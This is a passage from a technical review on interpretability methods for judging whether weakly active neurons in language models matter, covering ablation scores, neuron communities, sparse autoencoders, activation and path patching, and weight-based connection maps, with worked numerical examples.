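A weak contribution can change the output without being useful. Models represent more things than the residual stream has dimensions, so connections that serve one purpose produce side effects elsewhere, which researchers call interference.

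Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a one-layer ReLU transformer that they trained at Anthropic. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 units that approximate the MLP layer and are easier to interpret. Then, for each pair of components, such as an input token and an output token, they multiplied the matrices between them to get a single number, called a virtual weight, for the direct effect of the first on the second. The model has 331 million virtual weights.

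For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" in a capitalised word to any output raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so the harm is slight.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight changes the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

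Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The model's loss is 3.38 and guessing uniformly would give 8.32, so removing 85% of the weights undoes about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Ranking weights by size instead of effectiveness did much worse, so the size of a weight, like the size of an activation, is an unreliable guide to its importance.

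In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, though many of the averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Just 2.4% of the sample provided 90% of that benefit, and 13.6% provided 99%. The weights with the largest effects were all helpful, while those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

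In this model, most small contributions do almost nothing, and those with a modest effect include a good deal of noise. The useful weights are still numerous, since 13.6% of 331 million is 45 million. The analogy with neurons is loose because a virtual weight is a fixed connection scored over all text, while a weak activation occurs on one input. A one-layer model also has no later layers to amplify a small contribution.

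The distinction affects how to read the ablation results. Oikarinen and Weng ignore the sign of each impact, so their total includes noise as well as computation. Weak activations that randomly raise the loss on some images and lower it on others still add to a channel's impact. Any test of necessity that uses KL divergence has the same limitation, because it can count a neuron as necessary even if the neuron makes the predictions worse. Accuracy and loss do show whether a change helps or hurts, so the small drops in performance under CATS and TEAL could partly reflect the removal of harmful contributions along with helpful ones.

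Contributions can also cancel each other. One unit in Turner and colleagues' model responds to line breaks in code and receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention. These two inputs vary in almost exactly opposite ways, so their sum is roughly constant and carries almost no information about position. Removing just one of them would still disturb the unit considerably. Weakly active neurons could form such pairs too. If one neuron's activation fell just below the cutoff and its partner's just above, sparse activation would remove only the first, and the model would get worse because nothing would cancel the second.

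## What activation-based methods can and cannot detect

Identifying necessary neurons from their activations alone would be much faster than ablating neurons one at a time, because a single ordinary run of the model gives every neuron's activation on an input, while ablation needs a separate run for each neuron. But no method that uses only activations can always be right, because a neuron's effect on the output also depends on the weights that come after it, which don't affect its activation.

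### Two networks with identical activations

Suppose two transformers, P and Q, have the same weights except for the output vector of one neuron in the last MLP layer. In P, the vector points in a direction that raises the logit of the correct answer, and in Q it is all zeros. A transformer computes a neuron's activation before it uses the neuron's output vector, so this neuron has the same activation in P and Q on any text. So does every other neuron, because no MLP layer comes later.

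Suppose the activation is 0.1 on some input, and ablating the neuron to zero in P lowers the correct answer's logit by 3. In Q, ablating it changes nothing. The neuron is therefore necessary in P and idle in Q. Now take any score of the form

score = F(recorded activations)

F receives the same numbers from both networks, so it gives the neuron the same score in both. A method is therefore wrong about Q if it treats this score as high, and wrong about P if it treats it as low. This holds whether F is an average, a variance or something much more complicated.

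Changing the output vector of a neuron in an earlier layer usually changes the activations in later layers, so those activations could help show whether the computation depends on the neuron. But even a complete record of them may not be enough. Suppose two neurons in the same layer always have the same activation, a. In one network, the first neuron has the output vector w and the second has a zero vector. In an otherwise identical network, the vectors are swapped. The pair writes aw in both networks, so every later activation and logit is the same. But ablating the first neuron to zero removes aw from the first network and changes nothing in the second. Exact duplicates are unlikely in a trained model, but neurons with closely correlated activations cause a milder form of the same problem.

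### What the argument leaves open

P and Q show what is possible, but trained models might rarely resemble them. If neurons differ a lot in activation and the output is about equally sensitive to all of them, ranking them by activation will put them in nearly the right order. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces this pattern.

A method can also use the weights. The residual stream at one layer and the weights after it determine everything that follows, including the effect of an ablation. Even a little of this information helps. For example, norm-weighted magnitude separates P from Q because the output vector in Q has length zero.

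However, this measure ignores the direction in which the neuron writes, so it can't distinguish P from a third network whose unembedding doesn't read from that direction. A method that is always right has to account for all the later weights, which in practice means running the rest of the model or computing gradients back through it.

### How to find and test neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire provide the most direct evidence of how much activation-based scores miss. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for "neuron communities", small groups of neurons that the model's predictions repeatedly depend on.

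They began by scoring every neuron at the last token of ten million prompts and listing the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt. In the main experiment, the score was the size of the activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's most likely next token.

Shilov and colleagues then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared on the lists for the same prompt, and compared the count with the number expected by chance. For example, if two unrelated neurons each appear for 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together for about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. A pair that appeared together for 5,000 prompts would be more than 120 standard deviations above chance. They linked two neurons if their count was at least 8 standard deviations above chance.

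Shilov and colleagues used Leiden, a standard algorithm, to divide the resulting network into groups of strongly linked neurons. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared on the lists for more than 20% of prompts.

The final step was to ablate neurons to zero on ten million new prompts. A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests within some set of layers:

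- Ablating the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction substantially, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, changes it little, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
- Ablating the community along with those other neurons changes it substantially, again by at least 0.7.

Without the third test, any group would look sufficient in a layer that the prediction doesn't use.

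One community consists of six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". With the six neurons ablated, it is "crucial". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median of 0.053. (The group is necessary on most of these prompts, but the model can do without any one member.)

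Communities explained 10.3% of the new prompts within at least one layer, and 8.7% within at least four.

### Scores with and without gradients

Shilov and colleagues repeated the procedure with one million prompts and different scores for choosing the top five neurons. The table shows the share of about 852,000 test prompts that the first 10,000 communities explained.

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
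|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |
| Norm-weighted magnitude | 2.74% |
| Magnitude | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

Each of the three scores without gradients explained less than a third as many prompts as activation times gradient. Accounting for the length of the output vector raised coverage by only 0.02 points, so magnitude probably falls short mainly because it ignores how later components respond to a neuron's output. The choice of gradient mattered less. Coverage was still almost 9% when using the gradient for the token that actually came next or for the gap between the model's top two predictions.

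Multiplying the gradient by the activation raised coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%, so activations do contribute information. This is probably because a neuron with an activation near zero can have a large gradient. Setting such a neuron to zero changes almost nothing, so it takes up a place on the list without helping a community pass the tests.

Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled communities by taking communities found with activation times gradient and randomly swapping neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled communities are a demanding comparison because they still contain neurons that a gradient-based score had picked out. The activation-based scores did slightly worse than this, but that doesn't mean they were worse than choosing neurons at random.

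The experiment also favours activation times gradient, because all the tests ablate neurons to zero and this product is the first-order estimate of the effect of doing so. A neuron that matters because it is unusually quiet would get a low score, and ablating it would also have little effect in the tests. Standardised activations might do better in an experiment that moved neurons to their resting levels.

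The percentages, such as magnitude's 2.72%, also don't measure the share of important neurons each method finds, because coverage depends on how the procedure links and groups neurons too. Even the best-scoring method left about 90% of prompts unexplained. Shilov and colleagues say this could reflect the limits of their search as well as predictions that depend on many neurons.

Most importantly, the comparison measures how well each score finds important neurons in general, without separating weakly active neurons from strongly active ones. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, one that ranks 50th by activation is in the top 0.4%, but a list of the top five would still omit it. Most of the neurons that magnitude missed could be strongly active ones like this. Activation times gradient also favours active neurons, because a neuron with a tenth of the activation needs ten times the gradient to get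 the same score. To count the weakly active ones, one would have to rank each community member's activation within its layer on the prompts that the community explains.

### Features that take up little variance

Activation-based methods can also mislead when applied to whole layers rather than single neurons. Many look for the patterns that account for most of the variance in activations, on the assumption that a network uses large patterns more than small ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption by training networks to report several properties, or features, of an input, so they knew what each network was computing.

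In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, and it read both from the same layer in the same way. However, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations and the hard one only about 5%.

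Variance is a squared quantity, so a tenfold gap in variance means the hard feature typically moves the activations about a third as far as the easy one. This moderate difference was enough to hide the hard feature from two common methods.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and the rest are usually discarded. In the network with two features, the first two components separated the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature and captured almost nothing of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Its performance on the hard feature improved only when they kept at least four components.

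Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. By this measure, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network trained on easier ones.

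The bias also appeared in individual units. More units carried information about the easy feature than about the hard one, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. Labelling each unit by whatever explained most of its activation would therefore miss much of the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues also moved the activations along each feature's direction until the network's answer changed. A much smaller change was enough to flip the answer about the hard feature, without affecting the other answer. The network's final step was thus more sensitive to the direction with the smaller signal, which is how a weak activation can still affect the answer.

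Easy features take up more variance than hard ones for at least two reasons. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. There are also several ways to compute a hard feature, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rarer features also took up less variance, even when the network output them with perfect accuracy.

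Transformers trained on artificial sequence tasks showed similar biases, but there were exceptions. One type of image classifier favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. In another setting, training with the Adam optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. None of these experiments used a large language model, so we can't tell from them how big the bias is in one.

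Looking for small signals instead of large ones wouldn't solve the problem. In the network with two features, the final step combines the activations into two numbers, so at most two independent directions can affect the answers. All other variation is irrelevant, whether it is large or small. Finding the directions that matter requires the final layer's weights or an experiment that measures effects on the output.

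Ablation can also miss weakly active neurons. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to ablate with the same activation-based methods. Ablation can then confirm that a pattern the researchers found matters, but it can't reveal one they never considered.

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the original data. The intermediate values are encrypted too, so someone who looked only at them would see no readable trace of the calculation. This proves that a system can compute with information that its internal states don't display in any simple form, but it isn't evidence that language models do so. Calculating with encrypted data is usually very slow, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that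 similar practical constraints may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

### What sparse autoencoders can leave out

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vector, x, as a sum of a few directions from a long list that it learns. It first computes a set of numbers, z, called latents, and then uses them to build an approximation, x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

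x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b and c are learned constants, and each column of W_dec is one direction. Standard training minimises the squared length of the error, ‖x − x̂‖², plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero.

The squared error measures the size of what is missing, not its effect on the model's output. Suppose x contains 10 units of a direction A and 1 unit of an orthogonal direction B. Each unit of A raises a logit by 0.01, and each unit of B raises it by 3. Omitting A adds 100 to the squared error and lowers the logit by 0.1, while omitting B adds only 1 to the squared error but lowers the logit by 3.

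| Direction left out | Squared error | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 | −3 |

An autoencoder that can use only one latent for this vector will keep A and drop B, although B has 30 times the effect on the logit. With unlimited latents it could keep both, but real autoencoders may have fewer latents than the model has features. The penalty also discourages using many latents at once.

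Olmo and colleagues address this by changing which latents an autoencoder keeps. Their starting point is a common design that keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. In place of the largest zᵢ, they keep the latents with the largest values of

zᵢ (1 + β|gᵢ|)

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes along the latent's direction, and β sets how much the gradient counts. If we use the logit from the example as the measure, β = 1 gives A a score of 10.1 and B a score of 4, so the autoencoder keeps A. With β = 10, the scores are 11 and 31, and it keeps B. Training still minimises the squared error, but the autoencoder has to do so with directions that affect the output.

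In a middle layer of GPT-2 small, this version reconstructed activations about as well as the standard one and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. Fewer of its latents went unused (34% compared with 43% when each input used 32 latents). The clearest difference came from adding a latent's direction to the residual stream. On average, this raised the probability of the tokens the direction points towards over five times as much as in the standard version. Olmo and colleagues attribute this to fewer latents with little effect, rather than to a few with unusually large effects.

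Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training goal. They replaced x with x̂, ran the rest of GPT-2 small, and trained the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. With the same number of active latents, this autoencoder raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as a standard one did. For a loss increase of about 0.145, the standard autoencoder needed 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end one needed 28.

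This gap suggests that larger parts of the activations are not always more important, since otherwise training for reconstruction and training for predictions should lead to similar latents. But the end-to-end version may also have an advantage because it can reach the right prediction through different activations in the later layers. Activations in those layers did differ much more from the original ones. When Braun and colleagues also penalised such differences, the autoencoder needed 37 latents, with a loss increase of 0.125, so most of the advantage remained. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

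These latents are directions in the residual stream rather than neurons, so we can't infer from the results how many weakly active neurons matter. The results do illustrate that finding a small but influential signal takes information about the rest of the model, which both methods get either through gradients or by running it.

### What forward-only scores have found

Scores that need only ordinary forward runs have the advantage that nobody has to choose an output measure first. A gradient measures how much a neuron affects one chosen number, such as the logit of a particular token, and it can be zero for a neuron that affects something else. A researcher who doesn't yet know which behaviour to look for can record activations once and compare them in many ways later.

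Such scores can also find neurons that matter. Wilam recorded how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, respond to elements of the Python language. For a "for" loop, the method takes each neuron's average activation on the word "for" at the start of a loop and subtracts its average where the word has another role, such as in a comment. It then divides the difference by the usual spread of the neuron's activations at similar positions in ordinary code. The method links the 5% of neurons with the largest values (7,373 neurons) to loops.

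Wilam then zeroed these neurons at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token. For 14 of the 16 elements tested, this raised the loss more than zeroing the same number of random neurons did. The median difference was 0.40, and the largest was 5.95, for "try" statements.

Activations that respond selectively to a concept are thus a better guide than chance. How much better is less clear, because the random sets, like those in the tests on Wasserstein neurons, matched the selected ones in number but not in the length of their writes. The selection also depends on what counts as ordinary behaviour. When Wilam defined similar positions more broadly, the typical overlap with the original selection was 73% to 87%.

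Like other standardised scores, this one can pick out a neuron whose activation is close to zero but far from its usual value, though Wilam's test, which sets neurons to zero, would not detect that neuron's importance. (The norm-weighted average that Shi and colleagues used has likewise identified neurons whose removal weakens a model's refusals more than removing random ones does.)

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, used a different forward-only score. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Then they zeroed neurons in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing four neurons raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million, but zeroing any three of them left it below 25. In three models with 70 billion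 parameters or more, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activation or by gradient had far less effect.

The critical units in these results are mainly in the output of W_down, so most appear to be entries of the vector that the whole layer adds to the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons as defined here. Each entry combines contributions from every neuron in the layer. Qin and colleagues also zeroed units in the outputs of W_gate and W_up, and zeroing a unit in either output does ablate a single gated neuron. Zeroing the top ten of these units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

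The units Qin and colleagues found are also unlikely to be weakly active, because the score is the raw change in activation, and units whose values are large and vary widely tend to score higher. They argue that the units aren't just outliers in scale, because the collapse was almost identical at three levels of numerical precision. That makes rounding error an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out outliers in scale, since large values would behave the same way at all three levels.

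In their comparison with gradients, Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by the gradient alone. That ranking also did much worse than activation times gradient in the experiment on communities, so the comparison counts less against attribution than it may seem to. Their own score measures a neuron's response to noise, but it depends only on what happens before the neuron's output reaches the rest of the model, so it would be the same in P and Q. Only the later ablations established which neurons mattered.

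### Learning to predict importance

One way around the limit is to learn how activations relate to importance in a particular model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's weight matrices into pieces, each the product of one vector that reads from the input and one that writes to the output. A neuron's output vector in W_down is one such piece, but the method learns its own pieces, which need not correspond to neurons.

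A second network uses the model's activations to predict the causal importance of each piece at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the piece should leave the model's output unchanged. If g is 1, the piece has to stay. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues partly removed pieces up to the limit set by g, choosing some combinations at random and others to do as much damage as possible. They penalised any resulting change in the model's predictions, which raises g for pieces that the predictions depend on. A second penalty, on the sum of the g values, pushes the rest towards zero.

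Of about 10,000 pieces in use, an average of 205 had a predicted importance above zero at any one token. Keeping only those pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the predictions of importance are informative but miss a good deal. They also fail under stronger attack. With a harder search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's output rose from 0.8 to 25.

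Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a piece's causal importance from its activation, which is how strongly the piece responds to its input, scaled by the length of the vector it writes. For a neuron, this activation is close to norm-weighted magnitude. A piece can have a large activation but little importance if later parts of the model suppress its effect. This report is about the reverse case, a small activation with high importance. Comparing the two values at each token would be a direct way to count how often it occurs.

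Learned importance is compatible with the argument about P and Q because the predictor is specific to a single model. That model's later weights are fixed, so the activations at a layer determine what each ablation would change, and the predictor can learn this relationship from the ablations it is trained on. The relationship doesn't carry over to a model with different later weights. A predictor trained on P would still rate the neuron as important in Q, where the neuron has no effect.

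## Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. The rest of the model then runs as usual, so the result depends on the later weights as well as on the activation. Patching would therefore distinguish the networks P and Q, which no score based on activations alone can do.

### Patching a single neuron

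Suppose we want to know whether a neuron helps a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda describe a procedure that works for any component. For one neuron, the steps are:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in". The original is the clean prompt and the variant is the corrupted prompt.
2. Choose an output measure, such as the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".
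3. Run the corrupted prompt and store the neuron's activation at one token, for instance the last.
4. Run the clean prompt, but replace the neuron's activation at that token with the stored value. All later layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
5. Compare the output measure with its value in an unaltered clean run.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. The neuron's activation is 0.1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and patching the corrupted value into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. Changing the activation by 0.1 therefore accounts for 3 of the 8 points between the two prompts.

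If m is the output measure and a′ is the stored activation, the effect is

effect = m(clean run with the activation set to a′) − m(clean run)

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution by averaging the effect of patching it over many pairs of prompts, then taking the absolute value. Opposite effects on different pairs can therefore cancel.

The formula measures the effect of changing the activation to a′, not the activation's size. Patching can therefore detect neurons that matter because their activation is low, which ablation to zero misses, provided they are more active on the corrupted prompt.

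### Breaking a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

The steps above put a corrupted value into a clean run, which researchers call noising. One can also put the clean value into a corrupted run, which they call denoising. Noising tests whether the model needs the neuron's normal value to keep its answer. Denoising tests whether that value is enough to bring the answer back when everything before the neuron, and everything beside it, has processed the wrong prompt. (*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, pairs noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency in the same way.)

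The two can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with components A and B that feed a third, C, which produces the answer:

| How C uses A and B | Corrupting A in a clean run | Restoring A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | The answer breaks | No change, because B is still wrong |
| C needs only one | No change, because B still works | The answer returns |

Noising is thus the relevant test of whether a neuron is necessary, but it misses a neuron that has a substitute. The substitute may already be active, or it may respond only when the neuron is disrupted, which is a form of self-repair.

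Restoring a late neuron's activation can also make the neuron appear responsible for work done earlier in the model. In another of their examples, a made-up circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Restoring the neuron's activation alone recovers the answer, because that activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Noising shows that the answer depends on the head and both words as well as the neuron.

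### Path patching

Activation patching measures a neuron's total effect on the output but doesn't show the route that effect takes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find the route. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their corrupted prompts had the same structure but used three unrelated names.

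Path patching tests the connection from a sender to a receiver. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as senders, but the same steps work for a neuron:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its corrupted value, while holding the components between sender and receiver at their clean values.
3. Record what the receiver computes from this altered input.
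4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean value and the receiver set to what it computed in step 3. Everything after the receiver responds normally.
5. Compare the output with that of the unaltered clean run.

The definition of a direct connection depends on which components one holds fixed. Wang and colleagues held the other attention heads fixed but let the MLP layers respond, so their "direct" effects include effects that pass through MLP neurons. To isolate the connection between two neurons, one would also have to hold the MLP layers between them fixed.

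They found 26 heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task. Name Mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction, and S-Inhibition heads reduce their attention to the repeated name, "John". Two other heads lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, "Mary", so corrupting their direct path to the logits raised it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output for an input x is

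f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. If we number the copies, the output becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Setting x₃ to the corrupted input and the other three to the clean input changes only what passes through f₀ and then f₁. To test whether certain paths are enough to explain a behaviour, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the corrupted input into all the other paths and check how much the output changes.

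Path patching can test whether a set of paths is sufficient to produce a behavior, but a sufficient set may leave out components that contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical voters who decide by majority. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the voters passes the test, even though the excluded voters have the same role. If a small set of paths passes, that is therefore no evidence that the weakly active neurons outside it contribute nothing.

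### Tracing a weak write to its reader

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 0.1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and its output vector w has length 1. Three neurons in a later layer, X, Y and Z, read from the residual stream, and the dot products of their input weights with w are 10, 0.5 and −1. They raise the logit of the right answer by 3, 2 and 1 per unit of activation. A also raises this logit directly, by 0.2 per unit. X, Y and Z use ReLU and stay in its positive range, and the example ignores normalisation.

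| Path | Change in the later neuron's activation | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Through X | −1 | −3 |
| Through Y | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Through Z | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Directly to the logits | | −0.02 |
| All paths | | −3.02 |

Activation patching gives only the total effect, −3.02, which shows that the model depends on a neuron whose write has a length of just 0.1. Path patching also shows that nearly all of the effect passes through X. One can then check this explanation against the weights, where X's dot product with w should be unusually large.

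A neuron's effects along different paths can also offset each other. If a neuron raises a logit by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through a later neuron, patching it changes the logit by only 0.1, so by the working definition it isn't necessary on this input. Path patching measures the two large effects separately.

Kramár and colleagues found cases of this cancellation in MLP layers. For two of the components that a gradient-based estimate had most underrated, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. In the more extreme case, the other paths must have cancelled more than 90% of the direct effect. Cancellation this strong doesn't seem typical, since the median ratio was 0.77 among components that had a direct effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that paths often cancel only because of the particular texts tested. A neuron that looks unimportant for this reason could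 be necessary on other texts.

### Neurons that are the same on both prompts

Patching can miss an important neuron if its activation is similar on the two prompts being compared. If the activation is 0.1 on both prompts, patching replaces 0.1 with 0.1 and the effect is exactly zero, however much the model depends on the neuron. If the activations are 0.1 and 0.09, patching tests only the effect of changing the activation by 0.01.

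Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because they matter equally for both prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues may have found a real case among GPT-2 small's attention heads. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model usually continues with another number. They either patched a head's input using a prompt with a different number or corrupted the input with random noise. The table gives the probability that the model continues with a number. This probability is 88.1% in the unaltered model.

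| Altered heads | Different number | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Head 6.1 | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| All heads | 88.1% | 26.9% |

They speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping one number for another leaves that information intact, so patching has no effect. Noise removes it, but may also disrupt the computation by giving the heads inputs unlike any they normally receive, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

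Using several corrupted prompts makes patching miss fewer neurons. A neuron that responds to English text would have similar activations on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, but its activation should differ on Heimersheim and Nanda's Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro". Patching can't detect a neuron that writes nearly the same vector on all text, whichever corrupted prompt is used. Finding that neuron requires ablating it to some other value, such as zero.

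### The cost of testing every neuron

Patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) at one token takes one run per neuron for each pair of prompts. At 1,000 runs per second, this takes less than eight minutes for one pair, or about 13 hours for 100 pairs. The number of runs also grows with the number of tokens, because a neuron has a separate activation at each one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

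Testing neurons one at a time misses those with a substitute, so an exhaustive search would have to include pairs:

458,752 × 458,751 / 2 ≈ 105 billion

At 1,000 runs per second, this would take more than three years for one pair of prompts and one token. Path patching between neurons would take roughly as long, because about 102 billion of these neuron pairs have one neuron in an earlier layer than the other and so could be a sender and a receiver.

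Even testing components in pairs may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on their task when they knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but could no longer do it when they knocked out all of them. Its performance depends on those layers collectively, which testing them one at a time would not reveal.

An exhaustive search for single neurons is therefore practical on short prompts, but a search for groups has to start from a shortlist. Two ways to get a shortlist are to approximate the effect of patching with gradients and to look for strong connections in the weights.

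### Starting from the weights

The dot product of two neurons' weights shows whether the later neuron reads strongly from the direction in which the earlier one writes, without running the model on any text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who introduced path patching) scores every possible connection in a model this way. Between two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine similarity of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later one's input weights.

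GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. If their weights pointed in random directions, about 14 pairs would score above 0.2. In fact, 140,927 pairs do, and 2,066 score above 0.5. Scoring every connection took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and the same calculation for Pythia-6.9B took 11 minutes.

The score doesn't use activations, so it doesn't put weakly active neurons at a disadvantage. But it identifies only potential connections, so a neuron that is always off could score highly. The cosine also ignores the lengths of the two vectors.

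To test the ranking, Wang used GPT-2's induction heads, which let the model continue a repeated passage by copying what came after the same token earlier. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so the drop in loss on the repeat measures how well it copies. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly they connect to five induction heads, replaced the activations of the highest-ranked neurons with their averages, and measured how much of the drop disappeared. For comparison, Wang did the same with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer.

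| Neurons ablated | GPT-2 small | Random sets | Pythia-160m | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 37.1% | 5.1% |

Ablating the 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 ranked highest by their weights did far more damage than ablating random sets of the same size, so the weights clearly contain information about which neurons matter. But no small group of neurons was necessary. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1% of the effect, while ablating the five induction heads removed 61%.

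Ten times as many neurons did more than 30 times as much damage in GPT-2. This could mean that the neurons partly substitute for one another, or it could come from the measure, because loss rises slowly while a model is confident and faster once it is less confident. Wang doesn't report how active the 1,000 neurons were, so we can't tell whether weakly active ones contributed. Induction is also an unfavourable test for neurons, because it depends mostly on attention heads. Four of the five induction heads were among the three heads in their layer with the weakest connections from neurons.

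Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, combine the weights with activations. Their score for the influence of an earlier neuron on a later one is

(r·w)² × variance of the earlier neuron's activation

where r is the later neuron's input weights, w is the earlier one's output vector, and the activation is first divided by the same number that normalisation divides the stream by. An earlier neuron with a dot product of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 1. One with a dot product of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores only 0.16, although its activation varies 20 times as much.

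In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Knittel and Pfister kept the highest-scoring inputs to each neuron and replaced the rest with their averages. They then tested whether the resulting pre-activation still separated tokens where the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5 from other tokens. When they kept 5% of the inputs, the pre-activation was higher for a token of the first kind than for one of the second more than 90% of the time in most layers.

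They also tested weak activations directly, in the middle layer of each model. In addition to selecting by score, they kept only the strongest 15% or 5% of neuron activations in each earlier layer and set the rest to a typical inactive value. The results hardly changed, which suggests that weak activations in earlier layers seldom determine whether a later neuron becomes clearly active. However, the test wouldn't detect effects on activations that stay below 0.5, and Knittel and Pfister note that their experiments establish sufficiency rather than necessity.

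### Path patching in pruned models

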